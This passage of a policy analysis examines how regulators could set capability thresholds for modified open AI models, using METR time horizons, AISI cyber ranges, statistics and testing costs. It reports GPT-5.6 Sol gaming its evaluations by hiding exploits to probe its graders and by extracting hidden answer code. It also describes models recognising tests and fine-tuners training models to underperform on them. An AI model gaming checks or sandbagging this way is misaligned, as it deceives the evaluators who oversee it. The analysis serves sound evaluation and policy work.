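Suppose one fine-tuner raises a model by 0.3 in each of the four domains, giving an L1 distance of 1.2 and a maximum distance of 0.3. Another raises a model by 0.9 in reasoning alone, so both distances are 0.9. With an L1 threshold of 1.0, only the broad improvement counts as a new model, while with a maximum-distance threshold of 0.5, only the narrow one does.

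Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it takes every ability into account and, under certain conditions, adds up over successive modifications. Their choice makes sense under the AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model by its breadth. They acknowledge that profiles are unsuitable for catching modifications that improve a model at only a few specific tasks. With agentic fine-tuning, regulators are often concerned only with such tasks.

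A gain in cyber skill might hardly register, because none of the four domains measures the ability to break into networks. Burden and colleagues also left out planning and sequential decision-making, which was on the original list of 14 and which an agent needs for any long task, though they accepted that other selections would be defensible. Some of the gain would probably show up indirectly, since reinforcement learning on bug repair improved a Llama model's mathematics and general language understanding in the SWE-RL experiment, but nobody knows how much.

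A regulator could add planning and a cyber domain to the profile, but it would then have to reset the threshold, because the L1 distance grows with the number of abilities. A gain of 0.1 in each of the 14 original abilities gives 1.4, which is more than the 1.2 from a gain of 0.3 in each of four abilities.

Ignoring the direction of a change is also a problem, because losses then count the same as gains. Somebody who compresses a model too far and loses 0.3 in every domain has moved it by 1.2, the same as somebody who improves it by 0.3 in every domain. It would be odd to give the first person a provider's duties for making the model worse. A trigger concerned with risk should count only gains. Pacchiardi and colleagues were answering a different question, which was when a model has become a distinct one, and they deliberately set aside which modifications would turn a model into one with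 systemic risk.

### Comparing the answers one by one

The study's other direct measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), compares individual answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to study what happens when AI models grade or train one another. They found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

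CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement the two models show. It then divides the result by the most agreement possible beyond chance, which is one minus the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The adjustment matters because accurate models often agree even when they have little in common. On two-option questions, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of the questions, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

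To use CAPA as a trigger, a regulator would treat a derivative as a new model when its similarity to the original fell below a set figure. CAPA can detect narrow changes that a profile misses, and the regulator could choose questions about cybersecurity. It has several weaknesses for this purpose, though:

- It applies to multiple-choice questions, while an agent repairing software or probing a network produces a long series of actions. Goel and colleagues suggest an extension to questions with one exact answer, but have not tested it.
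- It is blind to direction, like the L1 distance, so a derivative that has got worse can also count as new.
- The full version uses the probabilities that a model gives to each option, so an exact copy of an unsure model doesn't score 1. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on every two-option question, both the observed and the chance agreement with its copy are 0.82, and the score is 0. The regulator would have to compare a derivative's score with the one the original gets against itself, or use a cruder version that considers only each model's top answer.

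The two methods can also disagree. A derivative might answer every question up to a certain difficulty exactly as before, then do far better on the next level. Its profile would change a lot, but most of its answers would stay the same. Another might keep the same profile while getting different questions right.

### Testing whether a proxy works

Both methods require testing. Besides compute and the amount of data, the cheaper proxies that Pacchiardi and colleagues list include the money spent, the variety of the training data and the size of the update to the weights. Their proposed experiment to find out whether any of these predicts the change in a model's profile has four steps:

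1. Choose one method of modification, such as fine-tuning on examples.
2. Apply it to several models, varying the compute, data and other quantities systematically.
3. Measure how far each model's profile moved.
4. If one quantity or a combination predicts the movement well enough, set the threshold on that.

The experiment has to be repeated for each method, because some get much more out of the same compute than others. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this is manageable because they believe most people use a handful of methods. The experiment would also be a reasonable way to check the EU's one-third figure.

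The result would depend on what the profile measures, however. Compute might predict changes in the four domains very well and still fail to predict cyber skill. A regulator worried about agents should run the same experiment with a cyber test and a test of long tasks in place of the profile.

### Several small changes in a row

Several people may modify the same model in turn, and the L1 distance shows how their changes accumulate. Suppose the limit is 1.0, and three fine-tuners each raise a model by 0.1 in all four domains. Each moves it by 0.4, well under the limit, but the final model is 1.2 from the original. If the regulator compares each derivative only with its immediate parent, none of the three is covered.

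The distances add up in this way only if successive changes affect different abilities or push the same ability in the same direction. If one fine-tuner adds 0.1 in every domain and the next removes it, the two changes total 0.8 but the model is back where it started. The regulator should therefore measure the distance from the original model and not just add up the steps. Merges are even harder to handle because a model that blends two derivatives has no single parent.

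It is less obvious who should be responsible for the total. The simplest rule would put the duties on whoever takes the model past the limit, here the third fine-tuner. That person made only a third of the change, but is the first who could have known that the total was too large. The first two fine-tuners published models within the limit, so it would be hard to justify imposing duties on them later because of what a stranger did.

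The regulator would also have to decide which model to measure later changes from. If it kept using the original, a fourth person who changed nothing would be covered too, since the model is already 1.2 away. It would make more sense to measure from the third fine-tuner's model once that person has met the duties.

A level rule avoids some of this, because the number of people who worked on a model doesn't affect whether it is above the line. But the regulator must still choose which of them to hold responsible.

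### How aviation treats modified aircraft

Aviation regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. Under US rules, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before the aircraft can enter commercial use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirement of supplemental type certificate* (2011), someone who makes a major change to a certified design, such as fitting winglets to save fuel, must apply for a supplemental type certificate, unless the change is big enough to need a new type certificate. Only the original manufacturer can amend its own certificate instead.

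*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires an applicant making a major change to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety requirements. A minor change goes through a much lighter process. Aviation thus uses both kinds of rule. The size of the change determines how much scrutiny the modifier faces, and a fixed safety standard determines whether the modification can go ahead.

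Chains of small changes also led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to tighten its rules in 2000. Approved changes had added up to significant differences from the original products, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). The agency now considers a proposed change together with all previous relevant changes when it decides whether the change is "significant". If it is, the modifier must generally meet the newest safety rules instead of older ones.

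FAA's *AC 21.101-1B* (2016), the agency's guidance on changes to aircraft designs, gives the example of an aircraft that was redesigned twice, from the X-100 to the X-200 to the X-300, while still being held to the original version of one damage-tolerance rule. Someone who now wants to change the X-300 must look at the combined effect of the earlier redesigns to see whether a newer version of that rule should apply. Applicants who plan several changes in sequence should also declare them all at the start, so that they can't avoid scrutiny by splitting up a large project. An older version, FAA's *AC 21.101-1* (2003), counted the accumulated change from the last time the newest rules were applied. This is much like resetting a model's starting point after someone has met the duties.

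Separately approved modifications can also interfere with one another. An autopilot may be safe on the original aircraft but not after another modification changes the drag. The FAA's *Compatibility of Changes to Type Design Installed on Aircraft* (2016) makes whoever installs the newest modification responsible for checking that it is compatible with the others. Installers should get engineering help if the assessment is too difficult. They don't have to redesign incompatible parts, but the aircraft can't return to service until someone has fixed the problem.

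A similar rule for AI models would require the latest fine-tuner to test the combined model and withhold it if it failed, but not to repair other people's work. That seems fairer than making the fine-tuner responsible for everything in the chain.

The comparison has limits. An aircraft's owner can give the installer its maintenance records, whereas many models on Hugging Face don't even have a model card. Aviation also requires approval in advance, which few people propose for every modification of an open model. Even in aviation, the definition of a significant change is unsettled. A committee that the FAA set up has recommended new definitions, and it was still adding to its advice in July 2026 (FAA, *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum*, 2026).

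### Skills that are already free elsewhere

A fine-tuner above the threshold might object that anyone can already download another model with the same skill. Suppose she raises a model from 50 to 70 on the cyber test when a different open model already scores 72. Her work gives attackers nothing new, and making her register would hardly reduce the risk. On this argument, the regulator should compare her model with both the one she started from and the best open model available.

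The argument against a fixed level gets stronger as open models improve, because a line meant for exceptional models can come to cover ordinary ones. A line set at 50% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025 would have missed DeepSWE, which scored 42%. By February 2026, it would have covered the unmodified 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 57.2% in a somewhat different test, and nearly every derivative of it.

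But a full discount lets the danger rise without limit. Suppose a rule covers only models that score more than ten points above the best open model. The best one scores 50, and then four developers in turn release open models that score 58, 66, 74 and 82. The rule covers none of them, because each beats the previous best by only eight points, yet the freely available level has risen by 32 points. This is the same problem as with the three fine-tuners, except that these developers may be unconnected.

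The discount can also overstate what is available. Many people who could run a small model on a laptop can't run one that needs a server full of chips. If the 72-point model refuses harmful requests and hers doesn't, the two aren't equivalent for an attacker either. A fair comparison would be with open models of similar size and with similar safeguards.

Burden and colleagues considered measuring models against other AI models but preferred to measure them against people, partly because they expected this to classify models more accurately. A human scale also stays roughly fixed. If a duty applied only to models that were better than most other models, the permitted level of skill would rise every year without anyone deciding that it should.

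Aviation's standard also changes over time. Someone who modifies an aircraft must normally meet the safety rules in force on the date of the application. But those rules change only when the regulator amends them, while a baseline tied to the best open model changes whenever any company publishes a better one.

A compromise would be to let the baseline rise only after someone has assessed the model that would raise it. In the example, the developer of the 66-point model would have duties as the first to cross the line at 60. If the assessment found the added risk acceptable, the regulator could raise the line to 66, and later fine-tuners below that score would have no duties. Otherwise, the line would stay at 60. Fine-tuners could still object, correctly, that the 66-point model was available to everyone, but the regulator would at least have decided once whether to raise the line, instead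 of letting it rise automatically with each new release.

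## Can autonomy and cyber skill be measured well enough to carry a legal duty?

A legal threshold of 60 points on a cyber test is fair only if two careful testers would usually agree on whether a given model meets it. The best current tests can produce that agreement for models that score far from the threshold. For models near it, the result can depend on luck or on the tester's choices, such as how to score a run in which the model cheated.

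### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks. Its researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its results, explains the procedure:

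1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI agents get. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person took 2 hours and another took 8, the length is 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates from experts or times from its own quality checks.
2. The testers put the model in a scaffold and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks.
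3. The agent then attempts each task in a larger set six times, which makes roughly 1,000 runs.
4. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them.
5. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

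Suppose the fitted curve for some model is p = 1 ÷ (1 + t/4), where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task in hours. The model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours. A law that covered models with "a time horizon of two hours" would have to specify the success rate, or it would be unclear whether the law covered this model.

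A four-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure fits the subjects agents are usually fine-tuned for fairly well.

METR also gives a confidence interval for each horizon, and the intervals are wide for strong models. The table shows three, from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

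| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating scored as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

If a law set the threshold at 8 hours, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would fall below it with some confidence, based on METR's figures. The best estimates for the other two models are above 8 hours, but both intervals include that threshold.

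The intervals widen at the top because testers need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR had already added tasks to deal with this in its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January (METR, 2026). The suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR still regards any measurement above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

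In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand from the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

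These difficulties matter less for small fine-tuners than they seem to, because they arise mostly at the top of the scale and open models usually trail the best closed ones. If the legal threshold were a time horizon of two or four hours, METR would have plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that.

### Simulated networks for testing cyber skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber skill in two ways. It uses a suite of separate tasks to test particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also builds ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and move through. Ranges test whether the model can combine its skills into a complete attack, which is closer to what lawmakers worry about.

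AISI spent five months building its hardest range, a simulated company network named Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median was about 15 hours. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the still older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

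AISI's previous ranges contained an attack path that the designers had planted, but Zero Energy didn't, so the models had to find their own way in. That makes the result more convincing as evidence about real networks. The result is also about as clear as a regulator could hope for. A law that applied to any model able to solve Zero Energy in at least half its attempts would cover GPT-6.2 Astra and exempt GPT-5.6 Sol, and hardly anyone could argue that the difference was due to chance.

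A cyber range that the strongest models always solve can no longer rank them, so researchers need a new one to track progress. But the old range can still serve as a fixed legal threshold, since that only requires testing whether a model can solve it.

### Three successes in ten, or six

Most borderline cases will be less clear. Suppose a law covers any model that finishes a certain cyber range in at least half of its runs. Model A finishes in 3 of 10 runs and Model B in 6 of 10. Only B met the threshold in these runs, but ten runs are a small sample, and either model might do better or worse in the next ten.

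A standard way to express this uncertainty is the exact 95% interval, which contains the success rates reasonably compatible with the results. For Model A, it runs from 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of ten-run tests, and one with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in about 2.5% of them. For Model B, the interval runs from 26% to 88%. Both intervals contain 50%, so ten runs cannot show which side of the 50% line either model is on. They also don't show that B is better than A, because two equally good models could differ by at least this much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

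More runs narrow the intervals but take more time and money. The table assumes that the models' success rates stay at 30% and 60% as the number of runs grows.

| Number of runs | 30% of runs succeed | 60% of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |
| 40 | 17% to 47% | 43% to 75% |
| 100 | 21% to 40% | 49.7% to 69.7% |
| 200 | 24% to 37% | 53% to 67% |

Forty runs are enough to show that Model A is below the threshold. Model B is only ten points from the threshold, and even 100 runs leave a little doubt about which side it is on. A model half as far from the threshold generally needs about four times as many runs for the same confidence.

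If the regulator counts successes in ten runs and applies the law at five or more, a model with a true success rate of 40% will be covered by mistake 37% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% will be missed 17% of the time. With 100 runs and a threshold of 50, both risks are below 3%.

A line at 50% may also be too high, because an attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable agent. If an agent succeeds one time in ten, and failed attempts don't alert the defenders, ten attempts on different targets will produce at least one success about 65% of the time. A law concerned with attacks might therefore set the line at 10%. Ten test runs are far too few to apply that line, because a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 31%.

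### How a rule about cheating could decide the result

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three very different time horizons from one set of runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

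METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table above. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is this wide because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. A law with a 12-hour threshold would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under the first method and cover it under the other two.

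METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

Each method is defensible. Scoring cheating as failure makes sense if the law is about long software projects, since the model didn't do the work. But it lowers the measured horizon of a model that cheats more often. A fine-tuner whose training tasks happened to reward shortcuts, as some of Cursor's did, could end up with a lower-scoring model and fewer duties. If the law is about breaking into computers, it would be strange to count a successful exploit of the test environment as a failure.

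A statute or regulation could address this by specifying the scoring method in advance. It might count cheating as failure when calculating the horizon and require a separate cyber test for any model that exploited its test environment. Even then, two testers might get different results. METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts affect how often a model cheats, and reviewers can only rescore the cheating they notice.

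### Errors that more runs do not remove

Repeating the same test reduces the effect of luck in individual runs. It does nothing about a badly chosen or badly conducted test.

The choice of tasks is one source of such errors. METR looked at GPT-5's performance on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a regulator tested a model like this on one range, the result would depend heavily on which range it picked, and 200 runs would only confirm the result for that range. Ten runs on each of ten ranges would be much more informative than 100 runs on one.

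Estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in those times included, and the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made tasks look longer and raised the horizons by 28–47%. A model with a measured horizon of 9 hours would rise to between 11.5 and 13.2 hours, which could take it over a 12-hour threshold. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The author used AI for nearly all the code but published it, so others can check the analysis.

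METR suspects that its human times are wrong in the other direction. The professionals it hires don't know the projects they work on, so they probably take longer than someone who does the same work every day. It is unclear how much the two errors cancel out.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a particular problem for a rule based on how much a fine-tuner improved a model. A duty triggered by tripling a model's horizon would apply to hobbyists who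 had improved a weak model slightly, but exempt people who had made a bigger advance with a strong one.

Scores also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A better scaffold, or a choice among several attempts, can raise a coding agent's score about as much as a round of training does. Burden and colleagues accept that the system around a model affects its measured ability, but leave open how far an assessment should take it into account. Open models are also harder to test, because METR has to find a company that runs them correctly, and a badly configured server can make a good model look worse.

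Elicitation errors mostly understate what a model can do, because testers can easily miss an ability it has but can't elicit one it lacks. AISI therefore describes its results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. For the same reason, it tested the OpenAI models without the cyberattack guardrails that the public versions have. Testers of an open-weight model should also remove its safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can do so.

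Some critics think the whole approach measures the wrong thing. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR took its human completion times from a small and biased sample. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research work. METR partly agrees, noting that its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to grade. Newsroom America reports that models also had to design new AI evaluations in the November update, and that METR's staff found none of them useful.

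This criticism is strongest against people who use the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers. A legal threshold only needs to sort models by capability. The measure can do that if a model with a ten-hour horizon is generally more capable than one with a two-hour horizon, even if neither figure describes what the models could do in an office. The criticism does affect cyber triggers, because mistakes rarely carry a penalty in METR's tasks. An intruder who makes a clumsy move on a real network may set off an alarm and lose access, so an agent could have a long horizon in METR's tests and still be bad at breaking into networks.

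### Leaked questions and fine-tuners who want to fail

Developers normally want high scores, so researchers worry about models that have seen the answers. Test items leak onto the internet and into training data, and models then score well from memory, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires any company that runs an open model on its behalf to retain no data.

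A legal duty reverses the incentive, because a fine-tuner who wants to avoid the duty wants a low score. Leaked questions may then harm an honest fine-tuner, whose model passes a cyber test from memory and comes under the law without having the skill. The dishonest fine-tuner has several easy ways to get a low result:

- choose a poor scaffold, or give the agent too little time or too few tokens to finish;
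- report a single attempt where an attacker would make twenty;
- train the model to fail when it recognises the format of the test;
- not run the test at all.

The third of these would be difficult to detect, especially as models may be getting better at recognising tests without being trained to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, as reporting more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Both observations make a low score harder to trust, though neither shows that a model deliberately did badly.

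Most of these tricks stop working if the regulator or an independent tester runs the test. A fixed protocol helps even when fine-tuners test their own models. It would set the scaffold, the number of runs, the token budget and the treatment of cheating, so choosing a weak set-up would break the rules. Since the model is public, anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. Fine-tuners could still train a model to hide its abilities, but that takes effort and intent, and few people who fine-tune models for ordinary purposes have a reason to do it.

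### Skills that attackers and defenders share

An accurate score can still be a poor guide to danger. The accounting company's bug-fixer might do well on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, because finding a vulnerability is often the first step in repairing it. The score would be correct, but the company would still be doing what security advisers recommend.

Ranges separate the two groups better. To solve one, an agent has to get into a network and move between machines without permission, and repairing accounting software gives it little practice at that. The separation isn't complete, because a test of skill can't identify the user's intentions. Security firms break into their clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they would also want an agent that solves ranges.

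That is a reason to be careful about which duties a score triggers. Registering the model and checking its safeguards seem reasonable duties for both a security firm and a careless hobbyist, but a ban on publishing would need more evidence than a cyber score.

### Compared with errors in counting FLOP

Compute counts also have errors, but they are usually smaller. A fine-tuner who assumes that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed when they ran at 25% will count twice as many FLOP as the chips performed. By comparison, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end.

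The EU's one-third rule is less precise than it looks, though, because it depends on the base model's computation, which the upstream developer may not have published. DeepSWE's fine-tuning computation could be anywhere from 0.6% to 28% of its base model's, depending on how much text Alibaba used. That nearly fifty-fold range is much wider than the uncertainty in most time horizons. The Commission's fixed fallback figures avoid this problem, but they set a threshold that has little to do with the model in question.

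These errors don't matter for most small fine-tuners, because they are far below the threshold. The accounting company could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still be exempt. A compute trigger lets these fine-tuners determine reliably whether the duty applies to them, but compute is only loosely related to risk. An estimate of cyber skill that could be wrong by a factor of two or three may be more useful to a regulator than an exact count of FLOP, as long as the law allows for the error.

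### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

A law can allow for measurement error by settling in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the law draws its line at success in half of all runs, and a model is tested on ten runs. If the regulator has to show that the model is above the line, using the 95% interval, it needs at least 9 successes. If the fine-tuner has to show that the model is below the line, the law covers every model with 2 or more successes. The burden of proof therefore decides whether the law covers a model with 2 to 8 successes. With 100 runs, it matters only for models with 40 to 60 successes.

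A regulator can save effort by starting with ten runs, exempting models that succeed at most once, treating those that succeed nine or ten times as covered, and running more tests only on the rest. The first ten runs would be enough 91% of the time to classify a model with a true success rate of 5% or 95%.

A regulator can also use a safety margin. If it is worried about models that score 60, and better elicitation often adds about 8 points, it can set the threshold at 50. The lower threshold will cover more models that are harmless, so a margin makes most sense where the duty is light.

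Another method is a presumption that the fine-tuner can rebut. The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk already works this way, and lawmakers could write a similar rule for capability:

1. If a model scores above the line under the regulator's protocol, the law presumes that the duties apply.
2. The fine-tuner can rebut this with further runs, with evidence that the test questions had leaked, or with results from a fresh test.
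3. If a fine-tuner who should have tested the model didn't, the law presumes that it is above the line.
4. If a fine-tuner followed the protocol and the model scored clearly below the line, the fine-tuner is safe from penalties, even if a better scaffold later shows that the model is dangerous. The regulator can still impose duties from that point on.

The third rule removes the advantage of not knowing. The fourth protects people who acted honestly from punishment for a tester's mistake. This protection matters because a low score is weak evidence of safety.

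Presumptions favour people who can afford to contest them, and a hobbyist may not be able to pay for 100 test runs on a cyber range. The duty that applies if they don't rebut the presumption should therefore be one a hobbyist can meet, or the regulator should run the extra tests itself.

### Using several tests at once

METR fell back on other evidence when its horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol proved unreliable, and a law could require the same in every case. Suppose there are three cyber tests, each of which wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and misses 20% of dangerous ones, and that the mistakes on one test are independent of those on the others. The regulator could combine them in different ways:

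| Rule | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 20% |
| Any of three tests | 27% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three tests | 2.8% | 10% |

Requiring two of the three is better on both counts than a single test. A regulator that cared mostly about catching dangerous models would prefer the middle row.

Assuming that the tests are independent is optimistic. If all three use the same weak scaffold, or the model has learned to recognise all of them, they will fail together. The tests should therefore differ as much as possible, for example by combining a cyber range, private tasks from another organisation, and a comparison with the base model in the same scaffold. Using several tests also makes it harder to train a model to underperform deliberately, because the fine-tuner would have to anticipate each one.

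### Revising the line on a schedule

Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and recommend that lawmakers make both the metric and the number revisable. For agents, both can go out of date quickly. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. Burden and colleagues designed their method of classifying general-purpose models to stay relevant for about two years, and AISI's hardest range did not last as long as its designers expected.

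The rate of growth is at least better known than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, although individual horizons moved a great deal. A regulator could plan its reviews around the trend with some confidence. But models could still improve eight- or tenfold between annual reviews, which California already requires for its definitions, so the regulator would also need the power to replace a leaked or saturated test at short notice.

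A model's measured time horizon can change even if the model stays the same. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite by about a third, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published horizons. If a law had referred simply to "METR's time horizon", these revisions could have brought some fine-tuners under it, or released them, when they hadn't changed their models. The law would have to name a version of the test and specify how to treat existing results when the version changes. The simplest solution is to follow aviation, where modified aircraft normally have to meet the rules in force on the date of the application.

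Test results should eventually expire, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A clean test result for a derivative that people still download could reasonably expire after a similar period, and somebody would then have to retest the model with current scaffolds.

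## Who would test modified open models, and at what cost?

### The price of one evaluation

Testing an agent costs far more than testing a model on a set of questions, because the agent has to carry out whole tasks, and one attempt often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each.

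The price of an attempt varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compared costs on the same leaderboard. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the cheapest agent cost $0.08 per task and the most expensive cost $32. A full run of the 50 tasks cost a median of $163, and testing one agent on the whole set of benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to test agents, reports that a single pass over the full SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars. A pass over a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model.

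The cost of testing an agent depends heavily on its scaffold. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. A law that specified the scaffold would therefore determine much of the testing cost.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most useful prices for testing cyber skill. A run on one of the institute's simulated networks, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models from China. AISI makes ten such runs per model. It also gives each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At the same prices per token, the two tests together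 would cost at most about $860 for GLM-5.2 and $22 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Those are the prices that upstream developers advertise for running their own models. Few companies will host a stranger's modified model, so its tester usually has to rent machines. At the illustrative $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, a server with eight H100s costs $576 a day. Tests of AI research skill need extra chips for the agent's own experiments. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, a full run cost over $300 in model fees and about $360 in GPU time.

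Staff time can easily cost more than the tokens. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. The Decoder reports that METR priced skilled human work at $150 an hour in a separate study, and at that rate a person-week costs $6,000. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because machines and tasks break and several people check the runs for cheating. METR has skipped some prominent models for lack of capacity.

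Building the tests also costs money. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers collected about 460 attempts by professionals, of which they could use 286. They recorded the professionals' screens and paid bonuses for success and speed. Paying five experts to attempt a 20-hour task at $150 an hour would cost $15,000. Testers pay this once per task, not once per model, but they pay again when they replace a task. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the suite it had enlarged a month earlier as nearly saturated.

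### Testing to find out whether you have to test

A capability trigger, unlike a compute trigger, requires fine-tuners to test a model to learn whether the duty applies to them. Testing is often the most expensive part of the duty, so someone whose model turns out to be below the threshold has already paid most of the cost.

The accounting company's training run took about 200 GPU-hours, or $600. A $500 screening test would nearly double the cost. A full assessment might cost $50,000. Three people working for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost $36,000, and tokens and machines would add to that. The $50,000 is more than 80 times what the company spent on training, and nearly twice what DeepSWE's developers spent.

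Suppose that fine-tuners produce 10,000 derivatives a year and that 50 of them are above the threshold. The screening test finds 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Every flagged model then gets a full assessment, which is assumed for simplicity to make no mistakes.

| | Screening test first | Full assessment of every model |
|---|---|---|
| Screening tests | 10,000, costing $5 million | None |
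| Full assessments | 239, costing about $12 million | 10,000, costing $500 million |
| Total cost | About $17 million | $500 million |
| Models above the line that the testers miss | 10 | 0 |

Of the 239 flagged models, 40 are above the line and 199 are not. About five in six fine-tuners who pay for a full assessment therefore do so because of a false alarm, which is a good argument for public funding of the second stage.

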